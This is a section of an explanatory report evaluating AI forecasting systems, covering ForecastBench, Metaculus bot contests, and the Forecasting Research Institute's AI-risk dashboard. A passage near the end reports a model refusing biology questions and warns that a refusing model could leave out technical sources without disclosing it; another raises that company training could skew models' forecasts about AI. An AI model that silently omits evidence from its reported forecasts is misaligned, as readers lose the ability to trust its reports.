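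### How accurate are they on ordinary questions?

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, includes "dataset" questions, which ask how published figures such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts will change, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so it could easily be due to chance. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

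The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. The objection is still reasonable, since working in teams is part of what made superforecasters accurate.

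Another problem is that forecasters see the market's price before answering the market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well by staying close to the price, which wouldn't help with an epidemic risk that nobody trades on. Some AI forecasts do seem to add information, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that combining its system's forecasts with market prices gave better results than the prices alone.

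Metaculus's contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because ten professionals and the bots answer the same questions at the same time. The professionals can also discuss the questions with each other. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

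| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), but the result doesn't rule out a modest lead for either side. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

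The questions all had answers within months, including some about health and pandemics. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, gives examples from the spring contest, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of LLM forecasts about catastrophes. The models forecast weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

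AIRO uses four models and reports the median of their answers. It picks the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and takes no more than one from each model family. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Because they come from only two companies, their forecasts may be less independent than they look.

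The dashboard covers human-caused epidemics at several levels of harm and over periods from six months to the end of the century, but its epidemic questions differ from the ones that biologists and superforecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey counted only deaths, and only those in 2028. AIRO adds up harm over a period, and $220 billion in damage can meet the same threshold as 100,000 deaths. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the corresponding damage figure was $1 trillion. AIRO's figures should therefore be higher even if the models and the humans agree about the danger.

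The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post omits the epidemic forecasts, which are on the dashboard, and focuses on global catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. The institute had asked the experts in LEAP, its human panel, similar questions about these catastrophes. The table compares the median forecasts.

| Catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
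| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts were more pessimistic than the experts' on every question. Their 19% is about twice the median superforecaster's 9% in the XPT and close to the median expert's 20% in that tournament. Models can evidently match superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions and still differ from them on long-run risk. However, the XPT was in 2022, and superforecasters might give a higher figure now.

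The models' forecasts also differed widely. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. With so few models, replacing one can change the median forecast even when nothing has happened in the world.

### What if AI advances faster or slower?

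AIRO has each model forecast what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be in six months. The model then forecasts the risks again, assuming the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast.

In September the models' median forecast for March 2027 was a score of 176. When each model assumed faster progress, with a score at its own 75th percentile (one it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded), its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The same factor would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

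Human experts expected a bigger difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, they put the risk five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. But LEAP compared two very different worlds in 2030, while AIRO compares an average six months for AI with a fairly good six months, so the two results could easily be consistent. Neither result can be applied to epidemics, because a pandemic may depend on particular AI abilities in biology that a general index doesn't measure.

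### Are AI forecasters good at conditional questions?

Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and a new test was under way. AIRO's estimate of how faster progress changes the risk is conditional, so it deserves less trust than its models' record on ordinary questions would suggest.

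Yet AI forecasters could eventually be very useful for separating the effect of AI matching virologists from the effect of faster AI progress in general. The biologists' forecast of 1.5% may have mixed the two. Researchers could ask an AI forecaster for the risk under many combinations of assumptions, such as AI matching virologists but progressing slowly elsewhere. Ten yes-or-no assumptions have 1,024 combinations, which is more questions than any human panel would answer but not too many for an AI forecaster.

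The answers would still need checking. Alexander describes the institute's plan to use *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what that change causes, which they can't do with an epidemic. Success in a game would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether the models understand biology and terrorism well enough.

According to Alexander, top AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, as have top human forecasters. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it has since solved one.

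### Would a contest reveal bad forecasts of rare events?

Suppose the true risk of some event is 0.3% and a bot says 1.5%. When the event doesn't happen, the bot's Metaculus score against someone who said 0.3% is:

100 × ln(0.985 ÷ 0.997) ≈ −1.2

That is about how far the bots trailed the professionals on average in spring 2026, and 99 questions were too few to distinguish that gap from chance. A bot could therefore exaggerate every small risk fivefold and still appear roughly equal to the professionals.

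The opposite error is also possible. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitical questions where data were sparse. Data on biological attacks are extremely sparse. However, these superforecasters compete with AI forecasters, and the narrow gap between them in the latest contests is a reason not to rely too heavily on the superforecasters' opinions.

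### Do the models repeat what people have published?

LLMs learn from text that includes human estimates of the risks they are asked to forecast. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%.

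The 241 forecasts agree, but they can't be treated as independent. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written. The narrow range may therefore result more from shared training data than from the actual risk.

Unlike the models in Kauk's study, AIRO's can search the web, so they could find the institute's own surveys and give forecasts close to the human median. That would be sensible if they were weighing the surveys as evidence, but their agreement with humans then wouldn't confirm that the humans were right. On global catastrophes, at least, AIRO's models weren't simply copying LEAP, because most of their forecasts were at least twice as high as LEAP's.

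Researchers could test for copying by giving a model false survey results and measuring how far its forecast moves. If a made-up survey result of 3% moved the forecast from 0.3% to 3%, the forecast would involve little independent judgement.

Individual answers are also noisy. Kauk asked each model the same question five times. Differences between models and settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest came from differences between repeats. A small weekly change in an AI forecast could therefore be noise, unless the forecast is an average of enough repeats to remove it.

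### Refusals and missing evidence

Safety training can make a model refuse questions about dangerous biology. GPT-6 Astra, one of AIRO's four models, refused some of the VCT's questions for this reason. Estimating the risk of an epidemic doesn't require laboratory instructions, so refusals shouldn't affect most of the work. But a model that avoids technical sources might underestimate how much other models could help an attacker, and readers couldn't tell from its final probability that it had left those sources out.

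A web search also can't find secret evidence. Human generalists usually can't see it either, but this problem may be easier to solve for AI. A government could run a model on its own secure computers, give it classified records of attempted attacks, and keep only the resulting probability. Unlike a human forecaster, the model needn't retain the evidence afterwards. Someone with access to the records would still have to check the model's reasoning.

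### Can a model judge the risk from systems like itself?

A company might train its models to sound reassuring about AI, or to reflect the company's own worries about it. Either kind of training could affect a forecast without any deliberate deception by the model.

AIRO's figures show no sign that the models understate AI risk. For 2100, the models' median for AI catastrophes is about 65% of their median for all catastrophes (12.3 ÷ 19), compared with 50% for the LEAP experts (5 ÷ 10). These ratios of medians are only a rough guide. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of existential risk. Those estimates may reflect a better grasp of AI's abilities, or just more influence from what worried people write.

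Almost none of the models in Kauk's study chose malicious use, the category that includes AI-enabled bioterrorism, as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. About 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI. That is a reasonable view about extinction, but when forecasting epidemics, a model that mostly associates danger from AI with loss of control might give too little weight to the chance that someone uses AI to start one.
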